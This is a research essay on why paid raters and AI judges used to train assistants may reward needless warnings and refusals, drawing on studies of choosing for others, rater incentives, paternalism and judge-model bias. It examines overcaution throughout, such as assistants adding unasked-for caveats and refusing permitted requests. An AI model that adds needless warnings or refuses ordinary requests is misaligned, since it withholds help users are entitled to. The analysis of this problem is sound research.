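Doctors may have to justify their choices in court if a patient comes to harm. Batteux and colleagues attribute doctors' extra caution when choosing for patients, which Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2012) also found, to fear of the legal consequences. The doctors in the 2012 study overestimated how much risk their patients would take, so simply trying to give patients what they wanted should have made them bolder. Their caution therefore looks more like self-protection, or like overruling patients for the patients' own good.

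Researchers could separate the fear of being sued from the effect of deciding for someone else by comparing doctors who treat similar patients in places where lawsuits are common and in places where they are rare. If fear of being sued is the cause, the difference between what doctors choose for patients and what they choose for themselves should be smaller where lawsuits are rare.

Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain why people are cautious when making medical choices for others. Most of the medical results in the meta-analysis concern people close to the chooser, and few people expect a friend to sue them over a hypothetical treatment. They might still imagine the friend blaming them, or their own guilt. Batteux and colleagues note that Atanasov also proposed anticipated blame as a reason for caution in an earlier meta-analysis, but few of the experiments have varied it.

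Fear of blame does not always favour the gentler treatment. In the survey by Ubel and colleagues, doctors were more willing to recommend a treatment that could kill or paralyse than to take it themselves. Fear of being blamed for the treatment's harm should have made them less willing to recommend it, while fear of being blamed for leaving a patient untreated should have made them more willing. Unless we know which the doctors expected to be blamed for, it is hard to say whether they were protecting themselves.

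### What sort of audience would make a rater cautious?

The evidence that accountability makes people more cautious is weaker than the evidence that choosing for others does. Researchers have published dozens of comparisons between choices for oneself and for others, and those in medicine show a modest shift toward caution. Only a few experiments have tested accountability. In some, people became more cautious, in others they became bolder, and in several they mainly became more consistent or more attentive to the odds. The study of doctors suggests that accountability can matter outside the laboratory, but it doesn't separate the effect of accountability from that of choosing for others.

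Accountability still has an advantage as an explanation, because it can apply to a rater who feels no concern for the user. Its direction depends on what her audience penalises. Suppose a reviewer would fault her with probability m for choosing an answer that lacks a warning, and with probability u for choosing one with a needless warning. If she cares only about avoiding criticism, she chooses the long ibuprofen answer when

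m > u.

This rule doesn't include the chance that the man will be harmed or how serious the harm would be, although both mattered when she was weighing the warning as a kind of insurance. If the reviewer objects to a missing warning in 1 case out of 50 and to a needless one in 1 case out of 200, she should choose the long answer even for a man who is in no danger. If the reviewer objects to needless warnings more often than to missing ones, she should choose the short answer.

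Doctors who fear lawsuits probably face a very uneven version of this rule, since patients may sue if they come to harm but seldom sue over an unnecessary test. A rater would become cautious in the same way only if she expected someone to look at her choice, believed before choosing that this person minded missing warnings more than needless ones, and cared about the verdict. Caution would probably also be more likely if this person never heard from the user, who could complain that the warning wasted his time.

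## How closely does a paid rater's task resemble deciding for someone else?

Premises 3 and 4 are about the rating work. The experiments can explain raters' caution only if preferring the answer with the caveat is a cautious choice on someone's behalf, and if the job affects raters the way choosing for another person affected participants. Rating projects differ a good deal in whose question the rater sees, what the company wants from her and who looks at her work, so some resemble deciding for someone else more closely than others.

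### Whose question is it?

A rater has less control over what happens to a user than participants in the experiments had over what happened to their recipients, because the user can ignore a warning. The user has also usually received an answer before the rater sees the question. OpenAI collected most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model from customers who had typed them into an earlier version. The man with the headache would already have acted by the time a contractor ranked the answers.

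A rater's ranking could affect only later users, and only slightly. Ranking four to nine answers produces 6 to 36 comparisons, so about 33,000 prompts gave OpenAI roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before it dropped the ties. One more vote for a long answer about ibuprofen would hardly change the reward model. Most people probably don't feel as responsible for a tiny influence over millions of answers as for full control over one, though a rater could reason that the two matter equally.

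The experiments offer little evidence about choosing for many people at once. Of the 78 results that Batteux and colleagues compared, 39 were about a stranger, 34 about someone close and only five about a group, none of them medical. Rating has no immediate consequences for anyone, but the same was true of many of the experiments. The choice was hypothetical in 41 of the 78 results, including all the medical ones.

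Anthropic's crowdworkers were barely choosing for anyone else, because they wrote their own questions and the reply they picked became the next turn of their own conversation. Bai and colleagues told those collecting the helpfulness data to consider whether a reply was an honest attempt to "directly help me". A crowdworker who asked about a real headache would have been both rater and user. Most of them presumably made up their questions for the job, though, and someone who doesn't need an answer may not mind if it is long.

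A more recent project is closer to the experiments. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that OpenAI has contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors first summarise what the user was trying to do, then criticise several answers and score them from one to seven. They don't see a username, but they see a summary of the user's past conversations, which can include personal details and sometimes a location. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, adds that Anthropic also has people review real conversations, though only from users who have agreed to it in their settings.

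A rater on Project Lily might learn that the man with the headache is 34 and runs marathons. She would have little reason to picture an 80-year-old with heart failure, and having to write down what the runner wanted might make her see the question as he does. If raters are cautious mainly because they don't know who is asking, this arrangement should make them less cautious. The proposed explanation, that people are more cautious when deciding for others, implies that some extra caution would remain.

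### What do companies ask raters to reward?

Anthropic let its crowdworkers rely largely on their own intuitions, but some of the guidance it gave them favoured caveats. In the longer instructions for the helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues wrote that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should be more humble and "encourage you to seek expert advice". One example was about introducing a new dog to a cat. The reply gave sensible tips and suggested a vet, breeder or animal trainer if serious problems arose, and Bai and colleagues praised it as correct and appropriately humble.

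A crowdworker who followed this guidance would choose the long ibuprofen answer without feeling especially cautious, much as others had chosen evasive replies when told to pick the more harmless one. But the same instructions warned against unnecessary chatter and said that a person with a practical question just wants a concise response. The man's question is both medical and practical, so the crowdworker would still have had to use her own judgement.

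The judgement of a few people could matter a great deal, because at one stage about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. Suppose those 20 contributed equally, five of them always preferred the long answer, and everyone else split evenly. The long answer would then win 60% of the comparisons, which in the earlier sketch of training is enough to put the warning into almost every answer. The experiments on deciding for others measure how people behave on average, so they can't be used to predict the tastes of five particular crowdworkers.

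OpenAI gave its contractors more detailed rules, some closer than others to deciding for someone else. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told them that if two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, they should rank lower the one more likely to harm an end user, meaning whoever the task would affect most in the real world. That is close to asking a rater to protect a stranger. But in borderline cases the rule was to prefer the answer one would rather receive oneself, so the rater chooses for herself, or at least imagines doing so.

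Pretending to be the user may not be enough. A rater can imagine having a headache at eleven at night, but she doesn't feel it, and she doesn't know what the user knows about his kidneys. Ouyang and colleagues also told contractors to mark down answers that were too long or that assumed facts the user hadn't given. Both rules give raters some reason to mark down a warning written for a frail reader.

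The form that the contractors filled in may have encouraged caution. Before ranking the answers, they gave each one an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to discourage self-harm. A contractor who had just checked five answers for harmful advice was probably still thinking about harm when ranking them. None of the questions in the published screenshot is about needless warnings, although one about expressing moral judgement might cover preachy caveats.

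Project Lily seems to encourage raters to notice the opposite fault. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists a patronising tone, flattery and too many emojis among the things the project's raters look out for. Other people handle the safety checks, and the raters don't assess accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. A Lily rater could reasonably decide that telling a grown man to ring his doctor about one tablet is patronising. But one rater described the guidelines as constantly changing and often contradictory, so it is hard to know how consistently raters apply this rule.

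### Unknown odds and unseen outcomes

A rater has to guess the odds of harm, and she may know too little medicine to guess well. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a report that contractors rating answers from Google's Gemini models had been free to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Under new guidance, they were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

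A rater without a pharmacist's knowledge can't tell whether one glass of wine is fine, but she can see that only one of the two answers contains a warning. She may therefore give the warning more weight than a pharmacist would.

Researchers can avoid this problem by discarding uninformed ratings. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a 2026 study of AI and work, workers judged five language models' answers to tasks from the labour market, without being told that AI had written them. The researchers asked nearly all participants whether they had enough information and context to judge the answers, and left out anyone who said no.

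Some raters may not know that their choice concerns a user. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They asked what would have helped with questions the workers had found confusing, which were often subjective ratings. About 69% wanted to know the purpose of the question, and 35% which platform would use the answers. Workers who don't know what their ratings are for are unlikely to feel that they are deciding for a stranger.

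Raters also seem to have no way of finding out what happened to the user, so they can only imagine it. In several of the investment experiments, participants saw how their choices turned out and could adjust. If a rater could do the same, she would probably become less cautious about rare harms. Suppose the short ibuprofen answer leads to harm once in 10,000 cases and she judges 50 such cases a week. On average, she would wait almost four years to see one bad outcome, and meanwhile she would hear about thousands of people who were fine.

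### Who checks the rater, and what does a mistake cost her?

According to Bai and colleagues, companies often check raters against "golden" labels. Researchers carefully judge a small set of examples, send them to every rater and see whose judgments match their own. Raters then have a reason to choose as the researchers would. OpenAI used a similar test when hiring raters, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement both on ranking answers and on spotting sensitive content.

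Anthropic did not select its crowdworkers this way. When it later compared their choices with those of its researchers, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues had also tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations, but found that people who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, so agreement was a poor guide to quality. They mainly judged crowdworkers on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. A crowdworker who wanted to keep the job therefore had good reason to write interesting questions, but no obvious reason to prefer answers with warnings.

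When a client rejects a Mechanical Turk worker's work, the worker loses the fee and their approval rate falls, which can shut them out of other jobs. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), researchers hired workers to hold conversations with AI assistants and accepted only those with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. A worker with exactly 1,000 completed tasks could have had at most 20 rejected. The researchers paid about $20 an hour, checked each batch of work with GPT-4o and by hand, and barred the roughly 6% of workers whose work they considered poor.

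Most of these penalties are for carelessness or cheating, which has little to do with caution. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22% of workers said a client had unfairly rejected their work for answering too quickly. About 42% said that when a task has a minimum time, they spend the rest of it on other things. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, researchers discarded and recollected about 43% of their initial data to ensure its quality. Such checks give a rater reason to look diligent. She might choose the long ibuprofen answer if she thinks it looks more careful, but she could look just as diligent by explaining well why she chose the short one.

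The recent dismissals at OpenAI's suppliers fit this pattern. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on projects that can involve more than 10,000 people. Some contractors check others' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast completion. One contractor called using AI "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. One Project Lily rater reportedly earns over $50 an hour, so losing the work would be expensive, but preferring short answers doesn't seem to put anyone's job at risk.

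Some raters don't try to choose well for anyone. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that he or she either picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst. Random choices weaken the other raters' preferences in the combined results. If one rater in five chose at random, a 63–37 preference for the long answer among the rest would shrink to about 60–40 overall.

Even conscientious raters may choose differently because of their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work could change what raters prefer. For example, someone might carry the strain of labelling harmful content into comparing ordinary answers. A rater who has spent the morning reading about overdoses could see the ibuprofen question as more dangerous than it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to look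 for such effects but haven't tested the idea on raters, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation.

### Three ways a rater could come to prefer the warning

Extending the earlier comparison of a warning with insurance helps to separate extra caution for a stranger from other features of the job. All the numbers are again invented. The chance that the warning prevents harm is now p × r, where p is the chance that the man comes to harm and r is the share of that risk which the warning would avert. With H as the size of the harm in money and c as the cost of reading, he wants the warning if

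p × r × H > c.

Suppose that p is 1 in 10,000, r is 0.1 because few people act on such warnings, and H is $500. The warning is then worth half a cent to him. If reading it takes five seconds and he values his time at about $15 an hour, it costs him 2 cents, so he would rather not have it.

The rater chooses the answer with the warning if

γ × p × r × H + q × B > k × c.

Here γ (gamma) is the extra weight she gives to harm because it would happen to someone else, and it equals 1 if she weighs the harm as he does. q is the chance that someone penalises her for leaving out the warning, B is the size of the penalty, and k is the share of his reading cost that she takes into account. The table shows the effect of changing γ, q and k from the man's own values of γ = 1, q = 0 and k = 1.

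| What is different about the rater | Reasons for the warning | Reasons against it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 cents | 2 cents | short answer |
| Extra caution for others (γ = 5) | 2.5 cents | 2 cents | long answer |
| A 2% chance of a $1 penalty | 2.5 cents | 2 cents | long answer |
| She feels a tenth of the reading cost (k = 0.1) | 0.5 cents | 0.2 cents | long answer |
| A little of each (γ = 1.4, a 0.5% chance of a $1 penalty, k = 0.5) | 1.2 cents | 1 cent | long answer |
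| She cares a tenth as much about everything (γ = 0.1, k = 0.1) | 0.05 cents | 0.2 cents | short answer |

Extra caution is the hardest of the three routes because, on its own, it changes her choice only if γ is above 4, meaning that she weighs the harm more than four times as heavily as he does. The medical experiments suggest a much smaller γ, although converting their results requires another assumption. Suppose that people one standard deviation apart differ by a factor of three in how heavily they weigh a harm against a nuisance. The average medical effect of 0.297 standard deviations then corresponds to a γ of 3^0.297, or about 1.4. The effect would have to be more than four times as large for γ to reach 4.

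A γ of 1.4 could still matter in close cases. If the chance of harm were 1 in 3,000, the warning would be worth about 1.7 cents to the man. He would still turn it down, but any rater with a γ above 1.2 would choose it. So extra caution could explain why raters like warnings that users only just reject, but not easily why they would like one worth a quarter of what it costs to read.

The burden of reading may be a more promising explanation. A rater has to read both answers before she can compare them, so choosing the long one takes her no extra time, and she doesn't share the man's impatience. This is partly a consequence of choosing for someone else, though it doesn't make her more afraid of the harm. But a rater who has read 200 warnings in a day may be more tired of them than any user, in which case k would be above 1.

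If the rater discounts the harm to the man and the effort of reading equally, she makes the same choice as he does, so indifference alone doesn't make her prefer the warning (see the last row of the table). But it makes her easier to influence. When she cares a tenth as much about both, a penalty worth 0.15 cents, or about a 1 in 670 chance of losing a dollar, is enough to change her choice.

Agreement checks could easily produce a penalty of that size. Suppose the company compares one choice in ten with another rater's, a mismatch costs the rater a dollar, and she expects 60% of raters to pick the long answer. Picking the short one makes a mismatch 20 percentage points more likely when the company checks, so it adds 2 percentage points to her chance of a penalty. That matches the figure in the table, and it would sway even a rater who cares about the man as much as he cares about himself.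 If everyone on the project expects the same majority, they all feel the same pressure, and averaging their choices won't remove its effect.

A check on agreement between raters pushes them towards the answer they expect others to choose, which is not necessarily the one with a warning. If raters on Project Lily expect their colleagues to mark down the advice to see a doctor as patronising, the check would push them towards the short answer without it.

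## What else could produce the same gap?

A rater could pick the long ibuprofen answer without being more careful for a stranger than for herself, perhaps because the instructions favour it or because its length doesn't inconvenience her. She might also think that other people are more vulnerable than she is, or that a sensible person asks a doctor first. She might have no preference and choose anyway. The judge may not be a person, and hired raters may see different questions from the ones most users ask. Several of these explanations predict much the same gap as deciding for others does, so the important cases are those where their predictions differ.

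### Thinking that other people are more vulnerable

*The Third Person Effect* describes surveys from 1945 in which nearly four in five people said that the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes to Jews in the United States, yet more than half expected other people's attitudes to change. W. Phillips Davison named this pattern in a 1983 article, *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. He proposed that people who see a persuasive message in the mass media generally expect it to affect others more than themselves, and that they sometimes act on this expectation. Later work supported his claim about the expectation. *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* (1991) found that almost 90% of respondents in two Midwestern cities thought the media influenced them less than it influenced others.

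A rater may reason in the same way about an assistant's answer. She understands that "one glass is fine for most people" has limits, but suspects that someone else would take it as permission to drink all evening. She can then prefer the warning even if she cares about the man with the headache as much as he cares about himself, because she rates his risk of harm higher than he does.

Misjudging the risk could lead a rater to favour the long answer more easily than extra caution could, since extra caution required the rater to weigh the harm more than four times as heavily as the man did. With the same invented numbers, a rater who misjudges the risk only has to think it is, say, 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Hardly anyone knows the true figure, so a mistake of that size would not be surprising.

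The effect doesn't always favour warnings, though. A rater who thinks other people are easily influenced might also expect a warning to frighten them more than it should, and so could prefer the short answer.

Asking raters whether they would want the warning for themselves wouldn't distinguish the third-person effect from the proposed explanation, because under either one a rater could skip the warning for herself and choose it for the user. It would be more useful to ask raters how many users would misread the short answer. If the third-person effect is responsible, raters who give higher estimates should favour warnings more, and a rater who believes this particular user understands the answer as well as she does should favour the warning no more for him than for herself. The proposed explanation implies that she would still favour it more for him.

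Davison also wondered whether people overestimate the effect of messages on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. In the second case, the man with the headache would be the one making the mistake. The gap between him and the rater would be just as wide, but the complaint that assistants warn too much would be weaker, because users would be rejecting warnings they needed.

### Wanting other people to live sensibly

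A rater may also have views about how people ought to behave. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied such views in an experiment without gambles, so attitudes to risk had little chance to affect the results. They had 303 participants in Cologne decide which payments a stranger could choose from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €2 today and €9 in six months; or €4 today and €2 in six months. Participants could remove options, send the stranger a message, or mark an option as not recommended. Their own pay didn't depend on these decisions.

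Across four such menus, participants removed the least patient option an average of 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. They generally believed that this helped the stranger. About 38% never removed anything.

Ambuehl and colleagues then asked where these judgements came from. The most patient participants imposed the most patience on others. They seemed to hold strangers to their own ideals, and they wrongly expected strangers to choose much as they would. If participants had instead been trying to save others from temptations they gave in to themselves, the least patient would have imposed the most patience.

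If raters project their own ideals, those who favour the long ibuprofen answer for the man should mostly want it for themselves too, whereas the proposed explanation requires some raters to favour warnings for him that they would reject for themselves. Projection would produce a gap between raters and users only if raters had more cautious ideals than users, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

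A refusal is a little like removing an option, while a caveat is more like advising against it. In the experiment, participants who never removed an option still advised against impatience about as much as the others did. So a rater who dislikes refusals, believing that adults should be free to decide for themselves, may still reward an answer that tells the man to ring his doctor.

But participants did take some account of what the stranger wanted. They imposed much more patience on people who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on people who were content to be impatient. So a rater of this kind should favour the warning less if she learns that the man is happy with how he looks after his health. The participants in the vaccine study by Petrova and colleagues did not take the other person's wishes into account.

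### Having no real preference

All the explanations so far assume that a rater prefers one of the two answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a preference. People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and on unfamiliar questions they often make up a view on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

To see how often people who rate AI are inconsistent, the researchers looked for raters who had judged nearly the same thing twice. They used two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored replies from AI models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts helpfully. The two scores differed by 15 points or more, which the researchers counted as inconsistent, in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. A check in the appendix that includes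 far more PRISM pairs gives 55%.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person scored an identical reply to the same prompt more than once. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning they couldn't see what preference anyone could have about the content.

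They classified another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which are more relevant to caveats. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater was thinking about. For the same reason, a rater could find a warning about alcohol responsible on one reading and patronising on the next.

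Wording also affected the ratings. One PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

If these inconsistencies were random, they would make the average noisier without moving it up or down. But the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters and took the majority view on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when the panels contained only consistent raters and 11 when they contained only inconsistent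 ones. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for about 11% of prompts.

Inconsistent raters were more permissive, so including them made the combined judgements less cautious. This counts against weak preferences as an explanation for the caution.

However, it is not entirely clear what the measure of inconsistency captures. For these comparisons, the researchers measured how much a person's scores varied within a theme such as privacy, relative to that person's scores in general, and did not use repeated items. Someone who marks every privacy question as dangerous counts as consistent, while someone who judges some dangerous and others harmless may count as inconsistent. Some of the permissive raters may therefore have counted as inconsistent because they drew finer distinctions.

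Weak preferences among raters could still leave an assistant with more warnings than users want, as in the earlier example of raters who split evenly. This could happen even if only half the raters have no preference. Suppose the other half share the users' 60–40 preference for the short ibuprofen answer. Raters as a whole would then prefer it by only 55–45. In the earlier sketch of training, users' choices would leave the warning in about 2 answers in 100, while raters' choices would leave it in about 12.

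A company could test this rival against the proposed explanation by showing raters the same pair again weeks later. A rater who was protecting a stranger should mostly choose the long answer both times. A rater with no real preference would often switch, and might also switch if the company reworded the question or reversed the order of the answers.

### When the judge is an AI model

An AI model has no stranger to protect or job to lose, so if it favours cautious answers, the cause must be something other than a person's concern or fear. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the Arena comparisons from his study of users. The models and the users judged the same answers to the same prompts, which avoids a problem with most of the other evidence.

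Users declared ties much more often than the models did, so the raw win rates are hard to compare. The table leaves out ties and gives the share of the remaining comparisons that each type of answer won.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 43% | 47% | 45% |
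| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Both models penalised ethical refusals, but less than users did. In regressions that controlled for length and the type of the opposing answer, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 23 when Llama judged and 12 when GPT-4o judged. For technical refusals, which cite a lack of data or ability to answer, GPT-4o's penalty was the same as the users' and Llama's was larger.

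The AI judges showed no such lean towards caveats. Users penalised an ethical disclaimer by 6 points, GPT-4o by 5 and Llama by 11. A line such as "I'm not a medical professional" might count as a technical disclaimer, since it admits a lack of expertise, but the models' penalties for those were 6 and 12 points, against the users' 9. On this evidence, AI judges could help to explain why assistants refuse more than users would like, but not why they add warnings. Both judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

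The judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than users did, but not caveats. This is evidence against one defence of the proposed explanation, that the judges inherited their preference from human raters who were being careful with strangers, because caveats are what a careful rater would most plausibly reward. A preference limited to ethical refusals fits better with training in which people or written rules put avoiding harmful content first. Pasch suspects that the models learned developers' safety goals, but he could not observe their training and doesn't claim to have identified the cause.

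Models may also not inherit raters' priorities faithfully. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined which principles human raters put first when principles conflicted, using two safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's. Reward models trained on the raters' choices closely reproduced their priorities. But training an assistant with such a reward model did not reliably pass the priorities on, and GPT-4o's priorities differed substantially from the raters'. So if raters were cautious, a reward model would probably pick that up, but an assistant acting as a judge might not. GPT-4o could still have inherited the priorities of its own raters, because OpenAI trained it on other people's ratings.

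Written rules could produce the gap more directly. In Anthropic's constitutional method, a model compares two replies using a principle drawn from a written list. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A judge that prioritises referral to experts will favour the reply that sends him to a doctor, while one that prioritises reducing anxiety will favour a gentler reply. If a list contains ten equally likely principles, and four favour the long ibuprofen answer, two favour the short one and four favour neither, a judge that splits evenly under the last four will pick the long answer 60% of the time. In the earlier sketch, that was enough to put the warning into almost every answer. If this is the cause, rewriting the list should change the number of warnings even if the company changes nothing about its human raters.

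Some of the caution in AI judges seems to be a reaction to particular words or features of a text. *OR-Bench* (2024) reports that models could label the question "what are categorized as illegal methods for stock trading?" as toxic because it contains the word "illegal". In an example from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a judge model accepted a step-by-step answer about making deepfake advertisements with a company's spokesperson without permission, citing the short section on ethics at the end. That section would probably not reassure a person who was worried about the spokesperson. These are single examples, but they suggest that we could recognise a machine's influence by warnings prompted by alarming words, whether or not anyone was in danger.

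It is hard to say how much of today's training relies on AI feedback and written rules. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of how its models apply written principles to revise and compare replies, but no AI lab's document from 2025 or 2026 seems to give the share of comparisons that AI models supply. That share matters a good deal for refusals, because replacing half of the users' votes with GPT-4o's verdicts would raise refusals' share of wins from 14% to about 26%. It would hardly matter for caveats if newer judges resemble GPT-4o, which penalised ethical disclaimers by almost the same amount as users did.

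### Different people and different questions

Hired raters and users might disagree simply because they are different people. How people react to refusals depends on who they are. Kireyev concludes that how much refusals drive users away depends on the deployment and can't be predicted from the model alone. GPT-4o lost more users to refusals in ordinary traffic than in riskier traffic. For GPT-4o-mini, the estimated losses were 1 point in ordinary traffic and 5 points in riskier traffic, but neither was distinguishable from zero. So it would be hard to guess how contractors differ from a company's customers without measuring both.

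The gap may come more from differences in the questions each group sees than from differences between the people. Suppose that everyone, hired or not, prefers the caveated answer 70% of the time on risky questions and 30% of the time on everyday ones. If 80% of the questions that raters see are risky, they will choose the caveat 62% of the time. If only 10% of users' own questions are risky, users will choose it 34% of the time. The two groups would differ by 28 percentage points despite having the same preferences.

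But a gap like that needn't make the assistant too cautious. The reward model could learn that people like warnings on risky questions and dislike them on everyday ones. The assistant would warn too much only if the reward model generalised the preference for warnings from risky questions to everyday ones. Something like this may have happened with the early Anthropic models that recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

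If the gap arose only because raters and users judge different questions, it would disappear when both judged the same everyday questions. The gap might shrink but would remain if raters favour caution because they are deciding for others. In Pasch's comparison, users and AI judges disagreed about refusals while judging the same questions, so a gap over refusals can arise without different questions. However, the comparison included no hired raters.

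### Which rivals have the most evidence?

The best-supported alternative explanation for why raters favour caveats is that they are following instructions. Companies have told raters in writing to reward referrals to experts, and a rater can do that without any concern for strangers. The next best-supported explanation is that the questions differ. The prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote as provocations were plainly unlike ordinary requests, but it is still a guess that their effect carries over to everyday questions.

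Weak preferences rank third. Ghafouri and colleagues measured them directly in people who rate AI, which no one seems to have done for the third-person effect or paternalism. But weak preferences can only stop training from removing warnings. They can't make it add them, and in PluriHarms the less consistent raters leaned away from caution. The third-person effect and paternalism could make raters actually prefer warnings, and research on other subjects supports both. The reading effort that raters are spared is also a plausible explanation, but it rests mainly on arithmetic. AI judges rank last for caveats, although for refusals they would rank just behind instructions.

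Most of these causes can work together. A rater with no preference is probably the easiest to influence, so a single sentence in the instructions could tip thousands of comparisons that would otherwise split evenly. If a company writes the same rule into the principles for its AI judges, human and machine ratings will be biased in the same direction for the same reason, so their agreement will not be independent evidence that users want the warning.

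Beliefs about users can also combine with extra caution for others. In the ibuprofen example, the medical experiments suggested that a rater might weigh the harm about 1.4 times as heavily as the man does, which raises the value of the warning from 0.5 to 0.7 cents. If she instead weighs the harm as he does but thinks he is three times as likely to come to harm as he supposes, the warning is worth 1.5 cents. Both values are below the 2 cents it costs him to read the warning. Together, the two effects make it worth 2.1 cents, so she chooses the long answer.

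## How could the explanation be tested on AI raters?

A direct test would compare people who judge an AI model's answers for themselves with people who judge the same answers for someone else. The design could draw on a similar comparison that researchers have made for ordinary conversations with AI models, though not for safety caveats, and on medical studies of how well people guess what a relative would want.

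### Users and outsiders judging the same conversations

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, hired 39 workers on Mechanical Turk, who held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. In half of the conversations, the worker talked about a personal emotional experience. In the other half, the worker asked about a topic such as the piano. After each conversation, the worker rated how much they had liked it from one to five. For 96 of the conversations, the researchers asked three outsiders to read the transcript and answer the same questions as if they were the user.

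The outsiders were not very good at this. The correlation between users' scores and the outsiders' average was 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the informational ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave his conversation the lowest possible score, while the outsiders' average was 3.67.

Some of this mismatch arose because the outsiders also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.20 for the emotional conversations and 0.11 for the informational ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With agreement this low, a rough calculation suggests that the average of three outsiders' scores could hardly correlate with the user's score above 0.65 for emotional conversations or 0.52 for informational ones. Relative to those limits, the outsiders did badly on emotional conversations and fairly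 well on informational ones, although with about 50 of each, the difference could be due to chance.

A low correlation doesn't show whether outsiders lean in a particular direction. If an outsider always scored a conversation one point below the user, the correlation would be perfect despite the bias. The average scores for informational conversations, 3.56 from outsiders and 3.96 from users, don't settle this either, because the users' average covers all the conversations and outsiders scored only a sample. Numaya and colleagues chose that sample to include roughly equal numbers of conversations at each level of how similar the user had found the assistant's style to his own. Users tended to like a conversation less when the styles seemed different, so they may have liked this sample less than the full set.

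Other work raises similar doubts about outsiders. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which outsiders misread users' emotions, and so relies on users' reports of how they felt. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues had outsiders rate transcripts on many qualities. The outsiders' scores for usefulness and satisfaction were moderately reliable once averaged, but their scores for many of the qualities reflected a single general impression. A rater who scored the ibuprofen answers separately for safety and brevity might likewise give her favourite the higher mark for both, so an experiment should rely mainly on which answer she prefers.

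None of these studies varied whether people chose an answer for themselves or for someone else, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so.

### How well relatives guess a patient's wishes

When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors often ask a relative to act as a *surrogate* and make the decision the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, covers 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

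Later reviews are not much more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. Spalding (2021) reviewed 25 studies in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* and found generally poor agreement, although the quality of the methods varied.

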